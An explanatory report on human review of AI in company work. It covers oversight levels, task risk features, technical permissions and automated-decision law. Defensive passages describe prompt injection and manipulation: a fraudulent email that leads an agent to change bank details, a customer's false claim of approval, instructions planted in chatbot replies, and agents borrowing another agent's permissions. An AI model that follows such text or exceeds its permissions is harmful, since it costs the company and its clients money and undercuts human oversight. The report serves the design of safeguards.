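# Which company tasks AI may do with and without human review

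## What does keeping a human in the loop mean when staff use AI?

Keeping a human in the loop means that a person must approve an artificial intelligence (AI) output or action before it takes effect. The phrase appears in company policies on chatbots, drafting assistants and software that handles transactions. Many employers set limits on these tools task by task, so an employee may use a tool freely for one task but need a colleague's approval for another.

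In one company, finance staff may use AI to forecast next quarter's sales or cash, but not to publish financial reports. In another, an AI assistant in the call centre may suggest replies to the employee who is talking to a client, but may not read the whole client file. These rules limit what leaves the company and what the AI can see, respectively. Other employers may set different limits.

### One invoice, three arrangements

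Suppose a company uses AI to check a supplier's 4,800-euro invoice for office chairs. The AI reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, and compares them with the company's order and the warehouse's delivery record. Up to this point, the process is the same however the company supervises the work.

With a human in the loop, the AI prepares a payment, but the payment doesn't go out until an accounts clerk opens it, looks at the invoice and the order, and approves it. If the clerk is on holiday and nobody covers, the supplier has to wait for the money.

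With a human on the loop, the AI acts without prior approval while a person monitors it and can step in. The AI schedules the payment, which appears on the clerk's screen with the day's other payments. The money goes out that evening unless the clerk stops it.

Under full automation, the AI makes payments with nobody watching. If anyone catches a mistake, it is after the payment, perhaps when they reconcile the accounts at the end of the month.

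With a human in the loop, a payment goes out only if the clerk approves it, whereas with a human on the loop it goes out unless the clerk stops it. Monitoring works only if the clerk has time to stop a payment before the bank settles it, because after that the company has to ask for the money back. If payments leave within seconds and the clerk checks the screen twice a day, the process is effectively automatic, even if the policy describes it as monitored.

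The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, adds a level called human support, where the AI recommends and a person decides. In the invoice example, the AI would mark the invoice as payable and the clerk would enter the payment herself. Nothing happens until a person acts, so human support also counts as human in the loop in the plain sense.

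Companies often mix the arrangements within one process. According to late-2026 findings from the market intelligence firm IDC, reported by the Cyprus Mail, one common safeguard in finance is for employees to review only the transactions where the AI's confidence score falls below a set threshold. If the AI handles 1,000 invoices in a month and 60 score below the threshold, those 60 have a human in the loop. The other 940 go out without prior approval, and they have a human on the loop only if somebody is watching them.

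The choice depends partly on cost, since the clerk's time and wrong payments both cost money. The break-even error rate is the AI error rate below which checking costs more than the errors it would catch. Checking also misses some errors. An escaped error is a mistake in AI output that the company uses, either because a reviewer missed it or because nobody reviewed it. For example, the clerk might approve a duplicate invoice or never see it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

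The definition also leaves open how carefully the approver must check the work. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the industry analyst Fern Halper separates people who actively reason about the work from people who review outputs and click "approved". In the same article, Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, calls "human in the loop" meaningless unless a company names the person responsible and lets that person object without penalty. Both are consultants giving opinions, but Leiva's condition is easy to apply to the invoice. A clerk whose manager treats every rejected payment as a delay has very little authority, even if the payment needs the clerk's approval.

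### Access, action and release limits

Human approval is one kind of control, and it comes late, after the AI has read its data and produced something. Company rules on AI fall into three types:

- An access limit is a rule on what data the AI may see.
- An action limit is a rule on what the AI may do, such as suggest, draft, send or pay.
- A release limit is a rule that AI output may not leave a team or the company until a named person approves it.

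The two running cases put the weight in different places.

| | Access limit | Action limit | Release limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance forecasts and reports | The AI works on the records that the finance team gives it | The AI may calculate and draft, but not file or send | **Main limit:** no report goes out until a named person approves it |
| Call-centre assistant | **Main limit:** the AI sees only part of the client file | **Also central:** the AI may suggest a reply, and the employee decides whether to use it | No separate rule, because the employee already stands between the AI and the client |

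In the finance case, whether a number needs human approval depends on how it will be used. An analyst can ask the AI for a sales forecast, compare it with her own estimate and discard it without sign-off. If the same forecast is to appear in a published report, a named person with a stated job title has to approve it first, even though the tool and the calculation are the same.

The call-centre case shows why approval cannot replace an access limit. Suppose the assistant reads everything a company holds on a client, including old complaints and missed payments, and then suggests a harmless sentence about delivery times. The employee can approve or reject the sentence, but by then the assistant has already read the client's records. If the company does not want the AI to have that information, it has to withhold it beforehand.

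All three types cover only the tools that the company knows about. If an employee pastes a client file into a chatbot on a private phone, the company's access limit has no effect. Staff use of AI tools that the employer has not approved is called shadow AI.

Companies also differ in how they enforce a limit. A company may write it into the staff handbook and rely on people to remember and obey it, or build it into the software, for instance by setting the payment system to refuse any instruction from the AI's account. A handbook rule may be enough for a tool that only drafts text, since a person has to copy the draft somewhere before it can do any damage. Relying on staff to remember a rule is riskier with tools that act on their own.

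### From assistants to agents

An AI assistant answers a question or drafts a text, and a person decides what to do with the result. An AI agent carries out several steps and uses other software. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes an agent as starting from a goal, breaking it into smaller tasks, using tools such as databases, looking at the results and revising its approach.

Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier writes to say that the supplier has changed banks and encloses a new account number. An AI assistant might draft a polite reply, which would be a nuisance. An agent with enough permissions could replace the account number in the supplier's record and pay the next invoice, say 4,800 euros, to the fraudster. It might do all this without a technical fault.

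A reviewer who checks only whether the agent's summary is correct will find nothing wrong, because it accurately reports what the agent did. The reviewer would do better to ask whether the action is allowed, which here means whether anyone authorized the AI to change bank details because of an email. The answer depends on the company's rules and on who sent the message, and neither is visible in the wording of the output.

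Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, that language models become consequential agents when the systems around them let their outputs change something outside the model. They treat permission as separate from skill, since a capable model may have no authority to act and a company can give broad credentials to a weak one. In their account, authority increases from recommendation, to reversible action under approval, to direct action. For the invoice, these levels correspond to an AI that advises paying, one that schedules a cancellable payment once the clerk agrees, and one that sends the money. Buying a better model does not move a company along this scale, because somebody has to decide to grant the permission.

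Checking an action also takes different evidence from checking a text. Zhu and Cai argue that verification has to compare the actual state of affairs with what the person asked for, instead of relying on the same model's judgment of whether it succeeded. The clerk would therefore check the agent's report against the bank record and the supplier's file. Zhu and Cai also warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove that a person has effective control, which applies directly to companies that rely on a human on the loop.

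Controls are easier to enforce when an agent sends the payment system a structured request than when it works through ordinary screens with a mouse and keyboard. A structured request names the operation, the supplier and the amount, so the system can check who sent it, reject it if it is invalid and keep a record. An agent working through screens may also encounter instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or document, which can redirect it.

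A person need not approve every step an agent takes. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that an agent assembling documents within tight permissions may need no approval, while a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement. Technology vendors like MongoDB benefit when customers automate more, but the distinction is sensible. Pan also points to a framework from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, with guidance on how banks can authorise an agent's actions, record them and hand cases over to a person.

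### How common the arrangements are

In work with serious consequences for individuals, it is still common for AI to recommend and a person to decide. A December 2026 opinion column in Business Standard gives three examples: banks that use machine learning to estimate default risk but leave the credit judgement to people, Unilever managers who make the final hiring decision after AI has screened applications, and Mayo Clinic physicians who review the output of AI tools. The columnist sees companies moving from fully automated decisions towards keeping a human in the loop.

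The Cyprus Mail reported that IDC expects finance departments to move the other way, gradually shifting to a human on the loop. Employees would design, monitor and improve automated processes instead of checking individual transactions, partly because people who check large volumes grow tired and inattentive. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the column is about loans, jobs and diagnoses, while IDC is writing about invoices, orders and accounting entries.

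IDC's survey found that 24% of organisations already have AI agents in production in finance. Finance respondents had introduced agents into 56% of their processes, though "introduced" may be a looser test than "in production". Depending on the task, 70 to 74% of finance and accounting respondents either review only exceptions or keep people involved in most decisions. These are quite different arrangements, so the combined figure doesn't show how many companies keep a human in the loop. A company that reviews only exceptions may let the great majority of its transactions through without approval.

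The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms, 52% were using agents, with 29% still piloting them and 23% past the pilot stage. The 23% is close to IDC's 24%, although the two surveys asked different groups different questions. In customer support, 252 firms reported AI at the pilot stage or beyond, compared with 115 in finance and financial planning.

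The Centre did not measure how often financial firms require approval in their own operations. It did ask vendors for the most autonomous level that their products allow, and the 143 answers split almost evenly:

| Most autonomous level the product allows | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| Human support: AI recommends, a person decides | 21% |
| Human in the loop: AI acts once a person approves | 29% |
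| Human on the loop: AI acts, a person can intervene | 26% |
| Full automation | 24% |

Half of the vendors sell a product that can act without prior approval. A bank that buys one may still turn approval on, so the table shows what is for sale but gives little evidence of daily practice. Among vendors of products built for finance, 60% offered the two most autonomous levels, compared with 44% of general-purpose vendors. The Centre suggests that specialised products have regulatory rules and risk thresholds built in, which may make customers more willing to trust them with narrow, repeatable jobs such as monitoring transactions.

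In the same survey, 55% of financial firms named loss of human oversight as a top risk, behind only data privacy (74%) and unreliable outputs (70%). Among regulators, 42% did. The survey option paired loss of oversight with "collective forgetting", where an organisation automates a job and can no longer do it by hand, so the 55% includes firms worried mainly about lost skills. The figure measures concern, not the number of firms where oversight has already failed.

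These figures need some caution because participation was voluntary and the answers are self-assessments. The Centre notes that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond, which would make the adoption figures too high. But the last answers came in almost a year ago and agents have spread since, which would tend to make the figures too low.

Companies' plans for AI agents are also ahead of their controls. A 2026 survey by Deloitte, a consultancy that sells AI services, found that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years, while 21% of respondents have a mature model for governing them, according to TechTarget. Firms and regulators disagree about who should be responsible when AI causes harm. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should bear primary responsibility, 38% of regulators chose the regulated financial firm, compared with 18%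 of firms. The firms' most common answer was that it depends on the case.

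## Which features of a task decide whether AI may do it without review?

Whether AI may do a task without review depends mainly on seven features. Six concern the work and its consequences, and one concerns how good the AI is.

### Seven features of a task

The first feature to consider is how much harm an error would do if nobody caught it. If AI misspells a name in the notes of an internal meeting, a colleague loses a minute. If it overstates revenue in a quarterly report, the company may have to correct the figure in public. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) draws a similar contrast in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), between an agent that carries out financial transactions and one that summarises internal meetings. Errors also do more harm when other systems act on them. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent invents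 an inventory figure, which leads to orders for too much or too little stock later in the supply chain.

An error does less harm if someone can undo it. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but it cannot take back an email it sent to a client. IMDA also treats a change as hard to reverse if it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. Companies can sometimes redesign an action to make it reversible. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a guide for heads of cybersecurity, recommends having AI disable unused firewall rules instead of deleting them, because staff can switch a disabled rule back on. A finance department could likewise hold the AI's payments until the next morning.

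Some output is also much easier to check. A clerk can compare an invoice with an order in under a minute, but checking a legal opinion takes someone who could have written it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, observe that agents do well at software partly because programs can test the output and errors show up quickly. Some errors never show up, such as when AI wrongly rejects a good job applicant. The company doesn't see the work that person would have done, and the applicant may never learn why they were rejected.

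It also matters whether the output leaves the company. Colleagues know the context of an internal draft and can ask about it, but outsiders may act on what they receive, and a correction has to reach all of them.

Personal data is a separate risk because even an accurate output can expose something private. IMDA adds that the risk grows if an agent's memory can carry sensitive data from one session to the next. Decisions about someone's job or credit also affect their rights, and the law sometimes requires a human to make or check them.

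The AI's error rate is useful only if the company has measured it on the task in question, with its own documents. A tool that codes office supplies correctly may fail on invoices that mix goods and services. Reid and colleagues distinguish between succeeding at a task under given conditions and succeeding consistently across repeated attempts. They also note that the confidence language models report is frequently inaccurate. This is a problem for finance departments that follow the practice IDC described and review only low-confidence transactions. A confidence threshold works only if high scores go with correct answers, which the company has to test. The acceptable error rate depends on what checking costs.

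Finally, someone has to be responsible for the result. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, splits this responsibility for an AI system that drafts internal reports. One person is responsible for whether the system suits the job, and the staff who use a draft must check and approve it. Naming a person doesn't help much if that person has no real control. The Straits Times column *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* uses the academic Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. A manager who has to approve 400 refunds an hour is in that position.

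### Ten tasks compared

The table applies these features to ten common tasks. Invoice coding means assigning an invoice to an account in the books, such as office furniture. The last column suggests a starting rule for a company that has no evidence yet on how well its AI performs, so the table has no column for the error rate. Companies with different customers or contracts may reasonably choose other rules.

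| Task | Cost of an escaped error | Can someone undo it? | Easy to check? | Leaves the company? | Personal data or rights? | Who answers | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Low | Yes | Yes, attendees know what they said | No | Sometimes | Meeting organiser | No |
| Internal forecast | Low, if a person decides what to do with it | Yes | Partly, against an analyst's estimate | No | Rarely | Analyst | No |
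| Invoice coding | Low | Yes, until the books close | Yes | No | Rarely | Accounts clerk | No, but check a sample |
| Small payment | Low each, high in total | Rarely | Yes, against order and delivery | Yes | Rarely | Head of accounts payable | Borderline |
| Change of supplier bank details | High | The record yes, the money rarely | Yes, with one phone call | No | Sometimes | Head of accounts payable | Always |
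| Customer refund | Low to medium | Rarely | Yes, against the order | Yes | Yes | Customer service manager | Above a set amount |
| Press release | High | No | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Head of communications | Always |
| Quarterly report | Very high | Only by public correction | No, it takes days | Yes | Rarely | Chief financial officer | Always |
| Job rejection | High for the applicant | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes | Hiring manager | Always |
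| Code going live | Varies widely | The program yes, its effects not always | Partly, with automated tests | Often | Sometimes | Lead engineer | Borderline |

One worrying feature can be enough to make a task need review, even if its other features look harmless. A change to a supplier's bank details needs approval every time because every later payment goes to the account on record. This is true even though a clerk can restore the old number in seconds. A call to the supplier's known phone number will settle whether the request is real, and the ease of that check is a reason to require it.

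The internal forecast is harder to check because the outcome isn't known yet, but an analyst reads it before anyone acts on it. If the company connects the forecast to a system that orders stock automatically, the forecast leads directly to action and belongs in a stricter row.

### Should AI make small payments alone?

Suppose a company wants to let AI pay invoices of up to 200 euros without approval. IMDA lists making payments, permanently deleting data and sending communications as examples of irreversible actions that may need human approval. Small sums also add up, because a fault in an automated process repeats. If the AI misreads a common invoice format and pays 300 invoices of 200 euros twice, the company loses 60,000 euros. A fraudster who learns the limit can avoid review by sending invoices for 195 euros.

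Ordinary software can check a small invoice by using fixed rules to compare it with the order and the delivery record. A clerk looks at the same records and is unlikely to look closely by the two-hundredth invoice of the day. IMDA describes a level of autonomy at which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

Most of the danger comes from how much the AI pays in total and whom it pays, and approving each invoice doesn't control either very well. The company could cap the AI's payments at 2,000 euros a day, let it pay only suppliers whose bank details have not changed for 60 days, and have the payment system refuse any invoice without a matching order. The system would then refuse the 195-euro fake because nobody ordered anything. The duplicate payments would cost at most 2,000 euros a day, and a clerk who reads the daily list would probably notice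 them the next morning.

Small payments can go out without approval under those limits, but they shouldn't if there is no daily cap. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses a similar ceiling for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the combined bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the system blocks anything outside the limits.

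### Should AI-written code go live without approval?

At Amazon, junior and mid-level engineers reportedly need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes, according to the Straits Times column. Dayos, a business-software company that IMDA also profiles, doesn't let its IT agent make code changes that affect real customers or records. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, lets its coding agent read files freely, but by default the agent needs approval to edit a file or run a command.

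The case for skipping human review is nevertheless stronger for code than for most work. Automated tests can check a change in minutes, and many companies can restore the previous version almost at once. If every correction has to wait for a senior engineer, the delay uses up much of the time that AI saved on writing the code.

But restoring the previous version of a program doesn't restore its data. If a faulty change deletes customer addresses or charges cards twice, the old version won't repair the damage. Tests also catch only the failures somebody thought to test for. When the same agent writes the code and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task will probably appear in both.

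Whether AI may change software without review therefore depends on what the change can affect. AI can correct the wording of a help page without approval if someone else wrote the tests and the system restores the old version when they fail. A change to the payment or login code needs an engineer's approval. Tencent similarly suggests looser settings for internal documentation sites and early prototypes, and stricter ones for projects that can reach sensitive data or live systems. A company that changes its software often should split this row of the table in two.

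### How published schemes sort actions by risk

Dayos's scheme is the closest to the table above. The company scored each type of request to its IT helpdesk on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The AI agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

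Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on, so it has an interest in presenting the scheme as a success. The line between the tiers is also unclear. Access requests are in the automated tier and permission changes are in the forbidden one, but granting someone access usually means changing a permission.

IMDA lists factors that make harm more severe or more likely and lets each company sort its own tasks, instead of imposing tiers of this kind. Several of the factors describe the AI system rather than the task, such as whether the agent reads untrusted web pages or comes from an outside supplier. So a company might let one tool code invoices without review but require approval for another.

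Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents involved. In the lowest tier, one organisation controls every agent. In the middle tier, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, and in the highest, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company's refund agent could therefore move up a tier when a customer uses an agent to request the refund, even if the amount and procedure stay the same. Reid and colleagues warn companies not to overlook such a change. They prescribe no particular controls, but one of their options is close to Dayos's approach, in which software handles low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact.

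Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a September draft, covers the behaviour of the company's own models and ranks instructions rather than tasks. The code comes first, then the policies of the organisation that runs the model, then the user's instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Some rules are absolute, including bans on helping with certain weapons and a duty to accept shutdown. Elsewhere, the model should weigh the likelihood, severity, scale and reversibility of harm. If it can finish a task only by breaking the code, it should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

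The schemes differ most in who judges the risk of an action, and when. At Dayos, people sort the requests before the agent starts work, while Microsoft leaves more of the judgement to the model during the task. A model can respond to circumstances that nobody listed in advance, such as a refund request that reads like blackmail. But the limits exist partly to contain the model's own mistakes, so a company should not rely on the model's judgement alone for payments or messages to clients. Microsoft doesn't propose relying on it alone either, since it also plans monitoring and wants models to use only the access a task requires.

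Organisations also disagree about how to handle the riskiest work. Dayos does not let the agent do it, while IMDA generally advises requiring human approval. Microsoft rules out some requests even with approval, because neither the user nor the organisation running the model can authorise them. The company accepts that its approach may mean giving up some generality, autonomy or capability, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*.

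There is little evidence yet on which scheme works best. Microsoft had not trained any model on the code when it published the draft, and Dayos describes only its own helpdesk.

### How a company enforces a limit

Suppose a call-centre AI may refund up to 50 euros, and a supervisor must approve anything higher. Putting this limit in the staff handbook does little by itself to enforce it. Dillon Gray, chief operations officer at IPT, a firm that sells Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, writes that general advice to take care does little for staff who are short of time. *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a framework for recording what security agents may do, cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security work as informal, with no policy at all.

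The company can also add a rule such as "never refund more than 50 euros" to the AI's standing instructions. This will work most of the time, but a language model processes the rule as text along with the rest of the conversation, and no separate step compares the amount with 50 before the refund goes out. A customer who writes that the supervisor has already agreed to 400 euros can make the model more likely to exceed the limit. Instructions can also lose their effect in a long conversation, because agents may lose track of earlier context.

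Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. Google and Singaporean government agencies tested agents that operate a computer like a human user, and planted instructions in the replies of a chatbot that the agents had to deal with. In some cases the agent followed the instructions and visited the web addresses they contained.

Reid and colleagues also cite research by Mireshghallah and colleagues, who gave AI explicit privacy instructions and asked it to summarise meetings with several participants. The AI still leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases. Notes of a confidential meeting therefore deserve more care than the first row of the table suggests.

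Newer models may follow instructions much better, but even a small failure rate matters when an AI handles many requests. If an AI ignored the 50-euro instruction once in every 1,000 refund requests, a call centre with 20,000 requests a month would pay out about 20 unauthorised refunds each month.

A technical permission avoids this by moving the comparison out of the model. The refund system rejects any amount above 50 euros that comes from the AI's account. The customer's message never reaches that part of the software, so its wording makes no difference. Other permissions work the same way:

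- A read-only account lets the AI look at records but not change them.
- A draft-only account lets it write a press release but gives it no means of publishing one.
- A spending cap limits each payment, the daily total, or both.

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose building whole applications on this principle in *Agent-Native Applications*. Software around the agents enforces the limits, so safety doesn't depend on the agents restraining themselves. Work pauses at set checkpoints until a person responds. Their prototype demonstrates selected parts of the design but is still far from showing that the design works in a large company.

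Permissions also fail if they are too broad. Gray notes that Copilot can show employees anything their accounts can open, which may include files from a department they left months ago. An agent that lacks a permission may also ask a second agent that has it to act, and the second agent may treat the request as legitimate. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action. A 50-euro cap on each refund doesn't stop eight 49-euro refunds to the same customer, so the company should also cap each customer's total.

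Fixed rules can't cover everything either. A spending cap won't stop an AI from being rude or promising a delivery date the warehouse can't meet. IMDA accepts that safeguards based on AI models may work best where a risk is hard to define, as with harmful content. It makes sense to use permissions to control money, data and sending messages, and instructions to guide tone and content.

For refunds above 50 euros, the company needs the AI to prepare the refund and a supervisor to release it from a different account, so that neither can do both. If the supervisor is unreachable, the refund should wait. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when the approval process breaks down.

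When a second AI checks the first one's work, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked independently, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Logs don't prevent anything, but they show whether the other limits worked. Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One*, a legal commentary, distinguishes a company's stated control, the mechanism that puts it into practice, and the evidence that the mechanism operated. For refunds, these would be the handbook rule, the cap in the software, and a log of which account requested and released each refund. Testing adds evidence before anything goes wrong. The consultancy Knovel tested an internal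 AI system at the Singaporean property company CDL by logging in as users with restricted access and asking it indirect questions about areas those users weren't supposed to see.

Someone also needs the authority to stop the AI. Reid and colleagues include in this authority the power to pause a process, withdraw the AI's access to other software, reverse actions that have not yet taken full effect, and switch to manual work. Without these powers, reviewers can't meaningfully intervene.

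An AI that is told to stop a task should not also undo the steps it has completed unless someone asks it to. One of Microsoft's test scenarios, reported by the Greek outlet InfoCom, checks whether a model halts a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative. Similarly, the refund AI would stop paying when a supervisor tells it to, but wouldn't try to take money back from customers unless asked.

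### Do task lists go out of date as models improve?

A company that wrote its list two years ago probably barred AI from work that it now does well. Singapore's digital ministry announced IMDA's framework on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and a revised version followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. A list in a staff handbook may go out of date just as quickly.

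This objection is strongest for tasks where the main worry is the AI's error rate. A better model makes fewer mistakes in invoice coding, so the company can check fewer invoices. But it doesn't help the company recover money from a fraudster's account, or change who answers for the quarterly report. Error rates on ordinary requests are also a poor guide to how the AI handles requests written to deceive it. With better models, the company might therefore apply a lighter rule to invoice coding and many refunds, but keep the current rule for changes to bank details. If the AI eventually makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer, it may be worth reconsidering the rule even for irreversible actions.

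Companies can give each limit a review date and a record of evidence. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, every workflow has a row that names the person accountable, the point of approval, the remaining risk, the events that reopen the decision and an expiry date. The companion *Tips for Leaders* adds that when a permission to act without prior approval expires, the AI needs approval again by default until the accountable person renews the permission. A missed review then slows work but doesn't leave an old permission in force unnoticed. The accountable person needs a documented track record and a business reason to give the AI more freedom. These are proposals for security teams, and neither guide offers data on how well they work.

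Scheduled reviews alone aren't enough, because a supplier may replace the model the day after one. IMDA recommends reopening the decision after a model update, a change in the AI's tools, a drop in performance or a new legal requirement. Limits that adjust continuously are further from practical use. Pan, the MongoDB executive, wrote in The Business Times that he suggested the idea to a senior figure at a global bank, who called it a difficult question that needed more analysis.

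Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has been loosening its limits on AI coding agents in stages. In October 2025 it gave the agents only to its own employees, for lower-risk systems, and barred connections to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and a controlled way to connect approved tools. It then began to extend the agents to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

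Approval records can help a company decide whether a task still needs approval. If a clerk reviews 1,200 of the AI's invoice codings in a quarter and corrects nine, the company has an error rate of 0.75% on its own invoices, assuming she really checked them. It might then drop approval and have her check a sample of 50 a month. Without this sample, it would have no new error rate when it next reviews the decision.

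## When does the law require a person to decide or check?

A company can loosen its own limits on AI as the AI improves, but for some decisions the law sets minimum requirements that apply even if the AI rarely makes mistakes. In the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom and California, the main rules cover automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Under these rules, companies can decide for themselves how to handle most office uses of AI.

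Rejecting a job applicant clearly falls under these rules. Taking meeting notes, forecasting sales and matching a supplier's invoice to an order don't, because none of them involves an important decision about a person. Most refunds aren't covered either, although National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a legal commentary, lists automated refusals of returns or payment options among the uses worth checking. Published accounts come under separate law, which can require a company's officers to certify them.

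California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, narrowed its rules after critics raised concerns that an early version could cover nearly all common business software, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The final text, the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. It exempts spreadsheets and calculators only if they don't do this, so a spreadsheet formula that rejects every job applicant with a score below 60 could still be covered.

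One EU duty does apply to ordinary office use. Companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed a stricter obligation to ensure that staff are AI-literate. A company can comply with the current duty by offering training, without adding any review.

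EU data protection law also limits companies to using only the personal data they need for a given purpose. A call centre therefore has a legal reason to restrict which parts of a client file the AI can read, even if nobody has to approve the AI's suggestions.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, deals with automated decisions in Article 22. People have a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, this is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break the rule even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions:

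- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

In all three cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A company that relies on an exception can therefore let AI decide first and have someone review only the decisions that people contest. This is a weaker safeguard than a human in the loop, because the decision takes effect before anyone reviews it.

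Lawyers usually call the 2023 judgment SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores were at issue. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

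The Court held that a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA had produced the score automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused the loan when a score was too low.

The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score. The bank generally couldn't explain it either, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

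According to a comment on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court treated the score as a decision because of the finding that banks rarely lent to people with low scores. If banks had often lent to them, the case might have ended differently.

Suppose Lena asks a bank for a loan, and a credit agency gives her a low score because of an unpaid phone bill. If the bank's website refuses her because of the score without any person taking part, Article 22 applies. The bank needs one of the exceptions, and Lena can ask for a person to look at her case.

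The bank might instead have a loan officer see the score next to the word "refuse" and confirm the refusal. A person would then formally make the decision. But if the bank's officers refused 392 of last year's 400 applicants with similar scores, the score would probably still count as the decision, as it did for OQ.

The decision is no longer solely automated if the officer opens the file, finds that Lena has since paid the bill, asks for recent payslips and has the power to grant the loan. This is true even if he refuses, for instance because her rent takes up most of her income, since he weighed the score along with other facts and could have gone against it.

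The law is less clear when a bank calculates the score itself. The gap that concerned the Court doesn't arise, because the bank can explain its own score. But an officer who follows the score 98% of the time adds very little to the decision, and the bank would take a risk by relying on his signature as evidence that a person decided.

The prohibition also applies outside lending. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber's system automatically suspended drivers with low customer ratings and drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The fine was almost 2% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, and the company has appealed.

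### What makes human involvement meaningful?

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this part of it from 5 February 2026. The Act replaced a general ban with permission subject to safeguards, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A company can now often rely on its legitimate interests to automate a significant decision, but it must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human review. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Mills & Reeve cautions that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK either.

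Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. It planned to publish the final version in the summer, and a code of practice that courts must take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

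Human involvement in hiring must be active and genuine, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

California's rules are more detailed. They apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

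- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

People need time to analyse an application, although time isn't on the list. The table shows how the four conditions could work in practice if an employer uses AI to score job applicants and a hiring manager has to make the final choice.

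| Condition | Probably meaningful | Probably a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The manager can interview an applicant whom the AI scored low | She needs a director's permission to depart from the scores |
| Competence | She knows what the score measures and what it leaves out | She takes a score of 62 for a 62% chance of doing well in the job |
| Information | She reads the CV and cover letter as well as the score | She sees only a name and a score |
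| Time | She has ten minutes for each of 30 applicants | She has an afternoon for 400 applicants |

In the last case, a four-hour afternoon leaves 36 seconds per applicant. Meeting the conditions can be expensive, because people with the authority to change decisions tend to earn more. According to a commentary in National Law Review, much of the review under California's test will probably fall on relatively senior staff.

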